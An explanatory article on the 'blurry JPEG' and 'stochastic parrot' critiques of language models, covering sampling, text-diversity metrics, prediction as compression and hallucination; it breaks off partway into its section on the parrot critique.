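# The "blurry JPEG" and "stochastic parrot" critiques of language models, and whether chatbot text is bland

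## How a language model writes, and how variety in text is measured

"Blurry JPEG of the Web" and "stochastic parrot" are critical descriptions of language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2023 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed image file, which keeps the outline of a picture but loses the detail. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that a language model strings together pieces of language from its training text without reference to meaning, and they called such a system a "stochastic parrot".

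People often cite the "blurry JPEG" and "stochastic parrot" images to explain why chatbot prose seems bland and why so much of it sounds alike. Neither of the texts that introduced these images sets out to prove that, and the explanation treats separate claims as one. A writer can recombine old material into something surprising, and a chatbot can produce a lively story but then give the same story to the next thousand people who ask. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly how a model chooses its words and what researchers count when they say that one set of texts is more varied than another.

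### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and engineers fix the list of them before training. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so that a frequent word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text.

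A program generates text by running the model in a loop. It reads off the probabilities for the next token, picks one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and starts over. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) pictures the model as a tree in which every text it could write is a path, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. An early token can change everything that follows. When Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, write love stories about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex.

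Developers can reshape the probabilities before the draw. The best-known control is temperature, which governs how skewed the distribution is at each token (Tevet and Berant, 2020, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*). A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a story begins "The old house was" and the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.5, "quiet" 0.3 and "haunted" 0.2. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the three values become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their total, 0.38, gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so "haunted" is almost half as likely as before. At temperature 2, the probabilities move closer together, to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks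 "empty" every time.

Entropy puts a number on how open the choice is. The formula multiplies each probability by its own logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The result is in bits. It is 0 when one word is certain, and about 1.58 when three words are equally likely. In the example, entropy falls from about 1.49 bits at temperature 1 to 1.23 at temperature 0.5. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture. It is 2.80 words at temperature 1 and 2.35 at 0.5. This small loss accumulates over a sentence. If a ten-token sentence had these same odds at every step, its most likely version would appear about once in 1,000 runs at temperature 1 and about once in 66 at temperature 0.5.

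Other controls exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, "haunted" would never appear in the story.

Raising the temperature may only partly reduce sameness in a model's text. Tevet and Berant found that measures of wording tracked the temperature closely, while measures of content did so much less. They concluded that such settings mostly change the form of what a model writes. The result is old, from models of the GPT-2 generation, but a higher temperature only flattens the odds on the next word, which is no reason to expect new ideas.

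Developers can no longer adjust the sampling settings on some leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenAI had already restricted temperature in some of its earlier models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, a user quoted an error message saying that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. A table that another user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows GPT-5.2 accepting the setting only with its reasoning mode off. Where developers cannot change these settings, how much the answers vary depends on the probabilities the model learned in training.

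### Base models and chatbots

Those probabilities come from more than one kind of training. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it continues whatever a user types. It may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with the answer or with more quiz questions, since both continuations occur on the Web.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example conversations, then use rewards to train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Rios-Sialer describes the helpful assistant that users meet as a particular set of paths through the tree, which also contains refusals, other personas and gibberish.

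Temperature and post-training both shift probability from some texts to others. Temperature applies one fixed formula at every token and can only sharpen or flatten the differences between probabilities the model already assigns. Post-training changes the underlying probabilities according to its examples and rewards, and can also narrow the range of likely texts. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found that the measured variety of answers from OLMo-2-7B, a small model, fell at every stage from base model to finished chatbot. Researchers often discuss this loss as mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few answers where many would be acceptable.

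The "blurry JPEG" and "stochastic parrot" critiques describe what happens when a system learns to predict text from the Web. They could be accurate about that stage and still fail to explain a chatbot's style, if much of that style comes from the next stage of training.

### Four places to look for variety

"Chatbots all sound the same" can refer to at least four things, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites research on each. The sentences within a single text may vary little in rhythm, vocabulary and register. One model may give similar answers when it gets the same request many times. Different models may answer the same request similarly. And different people may write similar things when they all use a model to help them.

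Intra-model and inter-model similarity have fairly settled definitions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) defines intra-model similarity as the average similarity between several answers that one model gives to one prompt, averaged again over all prompts. It defines inter-model similarity as the expected similarity between one random answer from each of two models.

Variety at one level does not guarantee it at another. A model could use a huge vocabulary and still tell the same story each time. Two models could each produce a wide range of stories, but both cover the same range. A chatbot might make each student's essay more colourful while making the whole class's essays more alike. When a question has several defensible answers, Dhingra writes, a model can give a different answer each time or give everyone the same balanced reply containing all the perspectives. According to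 Dhingra, current models lean towards the balanced reply, so each reader gets a range of views but the range doesn't vary between readers.

Blandness is a property of a single text, so a score for variety across many texts does not show whether any one of them is bland. A hundred copies of a great poem have no variety, yet the poem is not bland. A hundred tedious memos on different subjects may vary a great deal.

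More variety is not always better. The question about France, for example, has only one correct answer. In Dhingra's scheme, variation counts as error for such questions and as creativity when the task is a story or a brainstorm. The measures below are informative only for open-ended requests.

### Counting words

The simplest measures count repeated words. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) studied early conversation models that answered all sorts of messages with "I don't know". To measure the problem, they divided the number of different words in a model's output by the total number of words, and called the result distinct-1. For distinct-2, they counted different pairs of neighbouring words instead. A run of n words is called an n-gram, so these measures are known as distinct-n. On Twitter conversations, the objective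 function they proposed raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270.

Distinct-n depends on how much text is measured. Suppose each answer has ten words, four that appear in every answer and six that appear in no other. Three such answers have 22 different words among 30, a score of 0.73. Fifty have 304 among 500, a score of 0.61, even though any two answers are as different as before. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* had 50 model answers in each case and only about three human ones. Pooling each group's answers would have made the models look repetitive just because there were more of their answers, so the paper compares answers in pairs.

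Length causes the same problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news articles averaging 452 words with human-written summaries averaging 52, and the articles score as more repetitive on nearly every measure. One measure is the compression ratio, which is the size of all the texts together divided by their size after compression with gzip, a standard program that shrinks files without losing any data. A higher ratio means more redundancy. The paper recommends reporting length beside every score and not comparing scores for texts of different lengths.

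Self-BLEU compares texts with one another. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) scored each generated text against all the others, as if they were its references, and averaged the scores. A high average means little variety.

Counts of this kind are good at catching stock phrases but miss repeated meaning. Tevet and Berant asked people to write sets of five replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set ranges from "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" to "Why do you even care?" Another contains "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more ways of saying that nothing happened. By a hand count, the varied set has 22 different words among 25, or 0.88, and the repetitive set has 16 among 20, or 0.80. The scores are close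 even though the second set repeats a single idea. Across about 200 sets, distinct-n failed to separate the two kinds, while human raters told them apart clearly.

### Comparing meanings

Researchers use embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers average this similarity over all pairs in a set and subtract the result from 1 to get the average distance.

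The average distance is easy to compute but loses information. If a large collection splits evenly into two unrelated groups of identical texts, the average distance is 0.5. With four groups it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Each doubling of the number of groups adds less to the score, so scores differ little among collections that are already fairly diverse.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a better-behaved quantity from ecology. Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by an effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. The same step turned the entropy of "empty", "quiet" and "haunted" into 2.80 words. Texts do not come sorted into species, so the Vendi score starts from similarities. For n texts, write the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table K, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. Divide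 the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ, which act as the shares of the separate directions in which the texts vary. They are never negative, and they add up to 1, as shares should. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. For two identical texts and one unrelated text, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is about 0.637, and its exponential is 1.89. The three texts score below 2 because the duplicate adds no new content and makes one text more common than the other. A greater imbalance lowers the score further, so ninety copies of one text and ten of an unrelated one score only 1.38. Near-duplicates also lower the score. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22.

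The next table shows all four measures for sets of three ten-word texts. No word repeats within a text, and "different" texts have no words or meaning in common.

| Measure | Three copies | Two copies, one different | Three different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (high = varied) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU (high = alike) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average similarity (high = alike) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
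| Vendi score (high = varied) | 1 | 1.89 | 3 |

In such clear-cut cases, the measures give the same order. Only the Vendi score has a unit that is meaningful on its own, a number of texts. The score cannot exceed the number of texts in the set, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size. It also doesn't account for quality, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a measure that does. Its most important limitation is that it depends on how the researcher defines similarity.

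The measured gap in variety between human and model text depends on whether meaning or style is compared. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the human essays scored 89.0 for variety and the model essays 83.8, a difference of 6 per cent. With an embedding model for style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57, so the model essays had less than half the variety of the human ones. (The two scales are not comparable with each other, only the gaps within each.) The same essays could therefore support a report that models write almost as variously as people, or that they write with much less variety. The average distance in meaning was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, so that measure does not show even the 6 per cent difference.

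### How far to trust the scores

Average distance is nevertheless the most common embedding-based measure. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested it and 20 other measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing a collection contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). For a hundred stories, these are how many plots there are, whether one plot dominates, and how different the plots are. They built sets of five collections, each containing 10,000 items, in which only one component changed from one collection to the next, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly.

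Most measures did well on artificial data. On real sentences from Wikipedia, none did well on all the components, and the average distance was roughly half as accurate as before. The best measure was Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as points in a network, calculates the entropy of each point's distances to the others, and adds up the results. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using the average distance. Their ranking is less certain for chatbot answers, which run to paragraphs, because they tested single sentences. Some results also changed with the embedding model. For example, the average distance measured variety poorly with two of the models, but measured balance poorly with one and well with the other.

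Some embedding-based scores barely differ from one set of texts to another. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied BERTScore, which matches texts through the embeddings of their individual tokens, to human texts and to summaries by six models from around 2023. All the scores fell between 0.67 and 0.70. In the same paper, compression ratios and Self-BLEU did separate people from models once the researchers had cut every summary to the same length.

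Human raters can provide a check on automatic measures, and Tevet and Berant found that people judged differences in content much better than any automatic measure they tried. But their raters gave sets of poorly written texts lower diversity scores, so they had to be told explicitly to ignore quality. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten texts. The same bias may have affected the ratings in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where three people rated each set of five stories. One training method scored relatively worse for diversity with the raters than with the automatic measure, possibly because its stories were weaker. The ratings also matched poorly with plain embedding distance, which may miss differences in plot and character that a reader notices at once.

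Many researchers now use another language model to do the rating. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, notes that there has been little discussion of whether such judges, embeddings and n-gram counts agree with one another. Until that is clearer, a result based on one measure could depend heavily on which measure was chosen. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) addressed this by specifying a set of lexical and embedding-based measures before analysing its stories, and notes that there are millions of embedding models to choose from.

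## Chatbot output as a lossy copy of the Web

A base model trains on far more text than it can store, so much of that text is lost. Chiang's essay is about this loss and predates most of the research on it. Some steps in its argument hold up much better than others.

### Chiang's argument

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. Its three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. The company called in the computer scientist David Kriesel, who traced the fault to the way the Xerox machine saved space. As Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the machine cuts a scanned page into small segments, groups those that look alike and stores only one segment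 per group, which it prints in place of all the others. The same fault changed a 65 to an 85 in a table of costs.

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, restores the original exactly, while lossy compression, as in a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, takes up less space but restores only an approximation. A heavily compressed JPEG looks fuzzy, so the viewer can tell that detail is missing. The Xerox copies were crisp, and Chiang thinks this made them dangerous because readers had no reason to doubt the numbers.

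Chiang then asks the reader to imagine losing access to the Internet for good. You want to keep a copy of all the text on the Web, but your server has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression can't make the text small enough, so you write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those. You can no longer look up an exact quotation, but you can ask questions and get the gist. Chiang writes that ChatGPT is much the same thing, "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web".

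Chiang uses the analogy to explain why chatbots invent facts. He calls the inventions compression artifacts, like the wrong room labels. They are plausible, and readers can detect them only by checking the original. If a program discards 99 per cent of a text and then reconstructs it, much of the result will be made up.

Chiang also compares ChatGPT's mixing of styles to interpolation, which an image program can use to estimate a lost pixel from the average of the pixels around it. When ChatGPT uses the style of the Declaration of Independence to describe losing a sock in the dryer, Chiang holds that it takes two points in "lexical space" and writes what lies between them, like a blur tool for paragraphs.

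Finally, Chiang argues that ChatGPT's apparent understanding is an illusion created by lossy compression. A lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Because ChatGPT rewords its material instead, it resembles a student who has grasped the lesson. But it has to reword the material because it cannot store the exact words.

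Chiang does not claim that chatbot prose is dull. He distinguishes two kinds of blurriness, restating information in other words and making it up, and neither concerns style. He comes closest when he warns that a blurry copy of unoriginal work is a poor starting point for original writing. Anyone who uses his essay to explain blandness must also assume that a copy with missing detail comes out as an average of what went in. Whether it does depends on how the copy stores text and how a program reads it back.

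### Prediction as compression

A language model can compress text losslessly, and the method shows exactly how prediction and compression are related. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the same model. At each point in a text, both can calculate the probabilities for the next token, so the sender only needs to convey which token actually came. A token to which the model gave probability p costs

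−log₂ p bits.

In the story about the old house, encoding "empty" (probability 0.5) takes 1 bit, "quiet" (0.3) takes 1.74 bits and "haunted" (0.2) takes 2.32 bits. If the words occur with those probabilities, the average is 1.49 bits. This average is the entropy, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits to encode it. If an earlier page mentioned a ghost and the model raised the probability of "haunted" to 0.8, the word would take only 0.32 bits.

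Arithmetic coding can use fractions of a bit per token because it encodes the whole text as one number. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so that "empty" gets 0 to 0.5, "quiet" gets 0.5 to 0.8 and "haunted" gets the rest. If the word is "quiet", the program then divides the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 among the candidates for the next token. At the end of the text, the width of the remaining interval is the product of all the tokens' probabilities, and the program stores a short binary number from inside it. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token in order by checking which interval contains the number. The file size is therefore almost exactly the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), compression depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are.

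Developers minimise this same sum, called the loss, when they train a base model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) concluded that current training amounts to maximising compression. They compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia with several programs, including two language models, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

| Program | Compressed size, % of original | Including the program's own size |
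|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Small language model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,409 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008 |

Chinchilla shrank the text about four times as much as gzip did, although it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. It also compressed photographs to less than half their size, while PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5 per cent. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla mainly on text, so Delétang and colleagues attributed this to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the data it was compressing. The last column includes the size of Chinchilla's parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. Anyone who had to send the model along with the file would be sending 140 times the original.

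Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so part of its score could come from having seen the articles. Later work makes that less of a worry. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a language model with other predictors and reached 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training data ended. A byte has eight bits, so that is about 9 per cent of the original size, close to Chinchilla's figure. Compression has also become a way of rating models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) used it to compare them on outside texts, and *Information Capacity* (2025) also took into account the computation required, since larger models compress better but need more of it. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (2026) calls language models highly impractical for everyday compression because of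 the time and resources they use. It also found that a model could do less than half as well on unstructured English as on plain English.

All these results are lossless. The receiver recovers the text exactly because the stored number corrects the model wherever its best guess is wrong. If the receiver replaces the stored number with random digits, the model still produces tokens, each with the probability the model assigns to it. Chatbots generate text by this kind of sampling, so a chatbot is the decompressor running on random digits instead of a compressed file.

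### What the copy leaves out

Chiang's lossy copy is the model alone, without the stored number. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin puts the training text at tens of terabytes and the finished model on the order of gigabytes, so a ratio of a hundred to one is, if anything, an underestimate. But it doesn't follow that such a copy has discarded 99 per cent of the original, as Chiang says. A zip file of Wikipedia's text is two-thirds smaller than the original and has discarded nothing, and the best lossless programs reduce the text to about 11 per cent of its size. If the whole Web were as compressible as Wikipedia, a copy at 1 per cent of the original size would have room for roughly a tenth of the information that remains once redundancy is removed. The loss would still be heavy, but closer to 90 per cent than 99.

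What the model keeps depends on what helps it to predict. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied this with a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Z the model's internal representation of it, and Y the text that follows. I(X;Z) is the number of bits that the representation retains about the past, and I(Y;Z) is the number it carries about what comes next. The best compression minimises

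I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit of useful prediction is worth. The representation should drop any detail of the past that does not help with the future. During the training of OLMo-2-7B, the representations first gained information about the text to come and then shed information about the input, slowly approaching the theoretical limit. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had trouble with the second phase.

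The result supports Chiang's basic picture of training as lossy compression. It cannot show whether the losses make prose generic, because a point of view or a plot takes up much more text than the estimates cover. Most of them relate the representations to single neighbouring tokens, and the longest contexts are four tokens.

Unusual material may be lost first. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a model with limited capacity prioritises frequent knowledge over rare facts. The loss is also uneven. Chiang writes that a search for an exact sequence of words will never succeed, but *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) reports an argument by Cooper and Grimmelmann that models memorise some passages losslessly and compress the rest.

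### From lossy to blurry

Imagine that a film divides the critics. Half of them give it 0 out of 10 and half give it 10, and a program that has lost the individual reviews has to supply a score. If the aim is to keep the squared error as small as possible, a guess of g has an expected error of

½g² + ½(10 − g)²

which is smallest when g is 5. The error is then 25, compared with 50 for a guess of 0 or 10. The program will therefore answer 5, a score that no critic gave. This is how blur arises in an image. Where a pixel could have been black or white, the safest estimate is grey.

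A language model is trained to give a probability for each possible token rather than a single best guess, and the loss is lowest when those probabilities match how often the tokens occur. For the film, the ideal model gives 0 and 10 a probability of one half each, and 5 a probability of zero. The text the reader sees then depends on how the program picks from these probabilities.

| How the program picks a score | One answer | A hundred answers |
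|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared error | 5 | 5 every time |
| Sampling | 0 or 10 | About fifty of each |
| Always the likeliest, if 10 is slightly ahead | 10 | 10 every time |

Only the first row is an average. Sampling preserves the disagreement between reviews. Always choosing the most likely score removes it, but produces a hundred rave reviews, which are uniform but not lukewarm. So a program can lose every individual review and still produce output that isn't blurry.

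The photocopier in Chiang's own essay illustrates this better than the JPEG does. It was lossy but did no averaging: the mean of the three room sizes is 17.55, which did not appear on the plan. The machine used one real label for all three rooms, so the copy had sharp digits, wrong room sizes and less variety than the original. Chiang says that the blur in ChatGPT "doesn't make the picture as a whole look less sharp", but a blur that leaves the picture sharp is hard to recognise as a blur, so "substitution" would be a better name for it.

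Any compressor can serve as a generator, because the continuations it can store in fewer bits can be treated as more likely. Delétang and colleagues, who were not testing the JPEG analogy, gave gzip and Chinchilla the left half of photographs and sampled the right half row by row. Chinchilla's continuations looked plausible near the join and deteriorated further out as errors built up. Those from gzip, the worse compressor, were much noisier, whereas the blurry JPEG analogy would lead one to expect them to be smoother.

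The machine-learning researcher Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts that JPEG and language models are both lossy and distinguishes two ways a compressed distribution can differ from the true one. It can lose something that was probable (mode collapse) or make something probable that was not (hallucination). JPEG does the first, since many different photographs compress to the same image. The second is undesirable in an image file, but Cho argues that in a language model it is also the source of generalisation, because a model that gave probability only to texts it had seen could never write a new one. TWIML's *Writers*, an early reply to Chiang, illustrates the point with a photograph of someone's mother in the kitchen. Compressing the photograph will not produce a picture of her slaying dragons, but ChatGPT will write that scene on request.

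Training on prediction penalizes a model much more for dropping a real possibility than for adding a false one. Suppose that one model of the film's scores puts 10 per cent of its probability on scores that no critic gave and splits the rest evenly between the two real scores. Its average loss is 1.15 bits per score, instead of the minimum of 1. Another model invents nothing but gives 10 a probability of 0.99 and 0 a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is 3.33 bits. On this reasoning, a base model should tend to invent things rather than repeat itself. This fits what Khoriaty and colleagues found in OLMo-2-7B, where variety fell during the stages after base training.

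Chiang's example about a sock in the dryer includes the line "to separate his garments from their mates", which closely follows the Declaration's syntax and is entirely about laundry. The parody takes one feature whole from each source, whereas an average of the two would presumably be less stately and only partly about laundry. Interpolation may still be a fair word for what happens inside the model. Conklin also uses it, and explains that an unfamiliar prompt lands between familiar ones in the model's internal space, where nearby points already lead to sensible text. But the model interpolates probabilities there, and sampling then picks a definite word, such as "empty" or "haunted", since no token lies halfway between them.

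A model can still average opinions, though, without averaging words. It can write "critics were divided", or call the film flawed but interesting. A model trained only to predict reviews should produce such verdicts about as often as reviewers do. If it produces them much more often, there must be some other cause, such as a later stage of training in which people preferred balanced answers. Conklin says that post-training "changes the codec", meaning the rule for what to keep and what to discard. The model no longer has to preserve what helps to predict text, and can lose whatever doesn't help to please a reader. If chatbots do write the equivalent of 5 out of 10, post-training is a more likely cause than the compression of the Web into a smaller file.

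### Invented facts as compression artifacts

Chiang's account of hallucination has held up better, and theorists have since given it a precise form. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) considers a learner that has to answer N questions, each with K possible answers. The correct answers are picked independently at random, so the learner has to memorize them, which takes N log₂ K bits. For the birthdays of a million people, with 365 possible days, that is about 8.5 million bits, or one megabyte. A learner with less memory than this must get some birthdays wrong, even if it saw them all in training. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a program that judges whether a statement belongs to a set of facts.

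Real facts are less random than this, and a model can often infer part of an answer. But birthdays, page numbers and room sizes are nearly that random, which may be why the copier is such a good example.

Compression is only one reason chatbots make things up, and *The Cost of Compression* says that it is "not a complete theory of hallucination". Some facts were never in the training text. If a person's birthday appears nowhere on the Web, even a lossless copy would not contain it. Work by Kalai and Vempala starts from such missing facts. As *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* summarises it, a well-calibrated model must give some probability to possible facts it has not seen, and some of those will be false. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives evaluation incentives as another explanation. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", developers have a reason to build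 models that guess.

The JPEG analogy leaves out these incentives. It explains why a fact is missing from the model, but not why the chatbot guesses confidently when it could decline to answer. An image program doesn't have that option, because it has to put some colour in every pixel, even where it lacks the information.

### Paraphrase, calculators and understanding

Chiang argues that rewording is an automatic result of lossy compression and so proves nothing. An older argument suggests that rewording is harder than that. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) observed that people are bad at recalling a text verbatim but good at conveying its ideas in different words, and wrote that a program which could do the same would be "a powerful demonstration of AI". He also calculated that discarding the original wording would save little space. If there are 1,000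 ways to write a sentence, forgetting which one the author used saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character, a 100-character sentence takes about 100 bits, so a copy that lost only the wording would be about a tenth smaller.

A copy of the Web at one per cent of its size will therefore lose facts as well as wording, unless it can find rules for working those facts out again. A program that rewords a sentence correctly also has to tell the 1,000 versions that keep the meaning from the far greater number that change it. Chiang is right that different words alone are no sign of understanding, but rewording that stays accurate across many subjects is harder to dismiss.

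Chiang raises this difficulty himself by discussing the Hutter Prize. Since 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered money to anyone who can compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, now one gigabyte, into less space than the previous winner. The record was 115 megabytes when Chiang wrote, and had fallen to 110.8 by September 2024, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Hutter offers the prize because he believes a program needs to understand a text to compress it as far as possible.

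The prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, supports this with a Wikipedia passage that has words missing. One missing word is the number in a sentence that says how many types of reference there are and then names two. A reader can fill in "two" by counting the names, but a program that matches patterns may not. A program needs to store very little for each word it can work out.

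Chiang gives the example of a file containing a million worked sums. If each sum adds two five-digit numbers, the answers range over about 180,000 values, so a program that can't add needs about 17 bits to store each answer, or some two megabytes for the million. A program that can add only needs to store the rule for addition, which fits into a few hundred bytes, and it can also answer sums that aren't in the file. The best way to compress the answers is therefore to write a calculator, and Chiang accepts that the same logic applies to physics or economics.

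ChatGPT could not enter the Hutter Prize. One reason Chiang gives is that it does not reproduce the original exactly, but adding a list of corrections makes any lossy compressor lossless. (Some scanners do this with segments of a page, and Kriesel notes that Xerox seems to have left out the step.) ChatGPT's size is the bigger obstacle, because the rules count the decompressor as part of the file and limit memory to 10 gigabytes. They also forbid graphics processors. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size.

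Sending an untrained model avoids the size problem. The compressor trains the model on the text while compressing it, and the decompressor repeats the same training in the same order, so neither has to store the trained model. A program called nncp does this with a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. In March 2026 it held first place in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same gigabyte but has looser rules. It reduced the text to 107.3 megabytes, including the program, in nearly three days. On the same benchmark, gzip reduced it to 322.6 megabytes in under two minutes. The best compressor of Wikipedia on that list is therefore a small language model, which is roughly what we would expect from Hutter's argument. We can't tell from file sizes whether such a program understands Wikipedia. The prize's page says that a program that reconstructs text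 as well as a person should count as understanding it, but that is a proposal about how to use the word "understanding".

Chiang used the arithmetic of GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, to argue that language models had not inferred rules from examples. GPT-3 could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but with five digits it was right only about 10 per cent of the time. Its mistakes suggested that it failed to carry the 1, although the Web is full of explanations of carrying. Chiang concluded that it had learned only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

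This is a reasonable description of GPT-3, except that the model had evidently learned part of the procedure for addition. Ten per cent accuracy is far better than blind guessing among 180,000 possible sums, and Chiang himself notes that most of the right answers are not on the Web. One would expect a half-learned rule from a compressor that has not finished compressing, so the failure doesn't show that better prediction could never have produced the whole rule.

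Chiang's arithmetic example is out of date as evidence about language models in general. Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can work out a long sum column by column before they answer, including the carrying, or write a short program and run it. Writing a calculator is exactly what Chiang said the ideal compressor would do, but it is the weaker evidence, because the Web contains plenty of code for calculators and the program does the arithmetic outside the model. Working through the columns of an unfamiliar sum requires the model to apply the rule itself. The strongest models also prove theorems that nobody had proved before, and these proofs cannot be blurred versions of existing ones.

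These successes do not prove Hutter's claim either. Developers trained the newer models on problems with checkable answers as well as on Web text, and rewarded them for correct answers. Some of their skill at mathematics may come from that practice, which even a perfect copy of the Web would not contain.

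## Language models as "stochastic parrots"

According to the "stochastic parrot" critique, the Web contains people's words but not what they meant by them, so a model that learns from the Web can learn only how words go together. Chiang's essay is instead about what a model loses from its training text.

The phrase comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mainly about size. They object to the energy and money spent on ever larger models, and to collections of text too large for anyone to document. The parrot appears in the sixth of the paper's eight sections, which explains why readers might mistake a model's output for the words of someone who takes responsibility for them. In a conversation recorded in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender says the authors felt they were on thin ice with this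 part. In late 2020, people mostly used language models as components of larger systems, for instance to pick the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording.

### What the definition claims

The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data. Forms are the observable side of language, such as letters on a page or sounds in the air. The system relies on probabilities about how forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". A few lines earlier, the paper says that the generated text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. These seven claims need different kinds of evidence.

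| Claim about a model's text | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It consists of sequences from the training data | A search of the training data |
| Probabilities guide the choice of words | The design of the program, which nobody disputes |
| The stitching is haphazard | Experiments on whether models plan ahead |
| No model of the world lies behind it | Experiments on models' internal states, given a definition of "model of the world" |
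| No model of the reader lies behind it | The same, given a definition of "model of the reader" |
| No communicative intent lies behind it | Mostly a definition of intent |
| It makes no reference to meaning | Mostly a definition of meaning |

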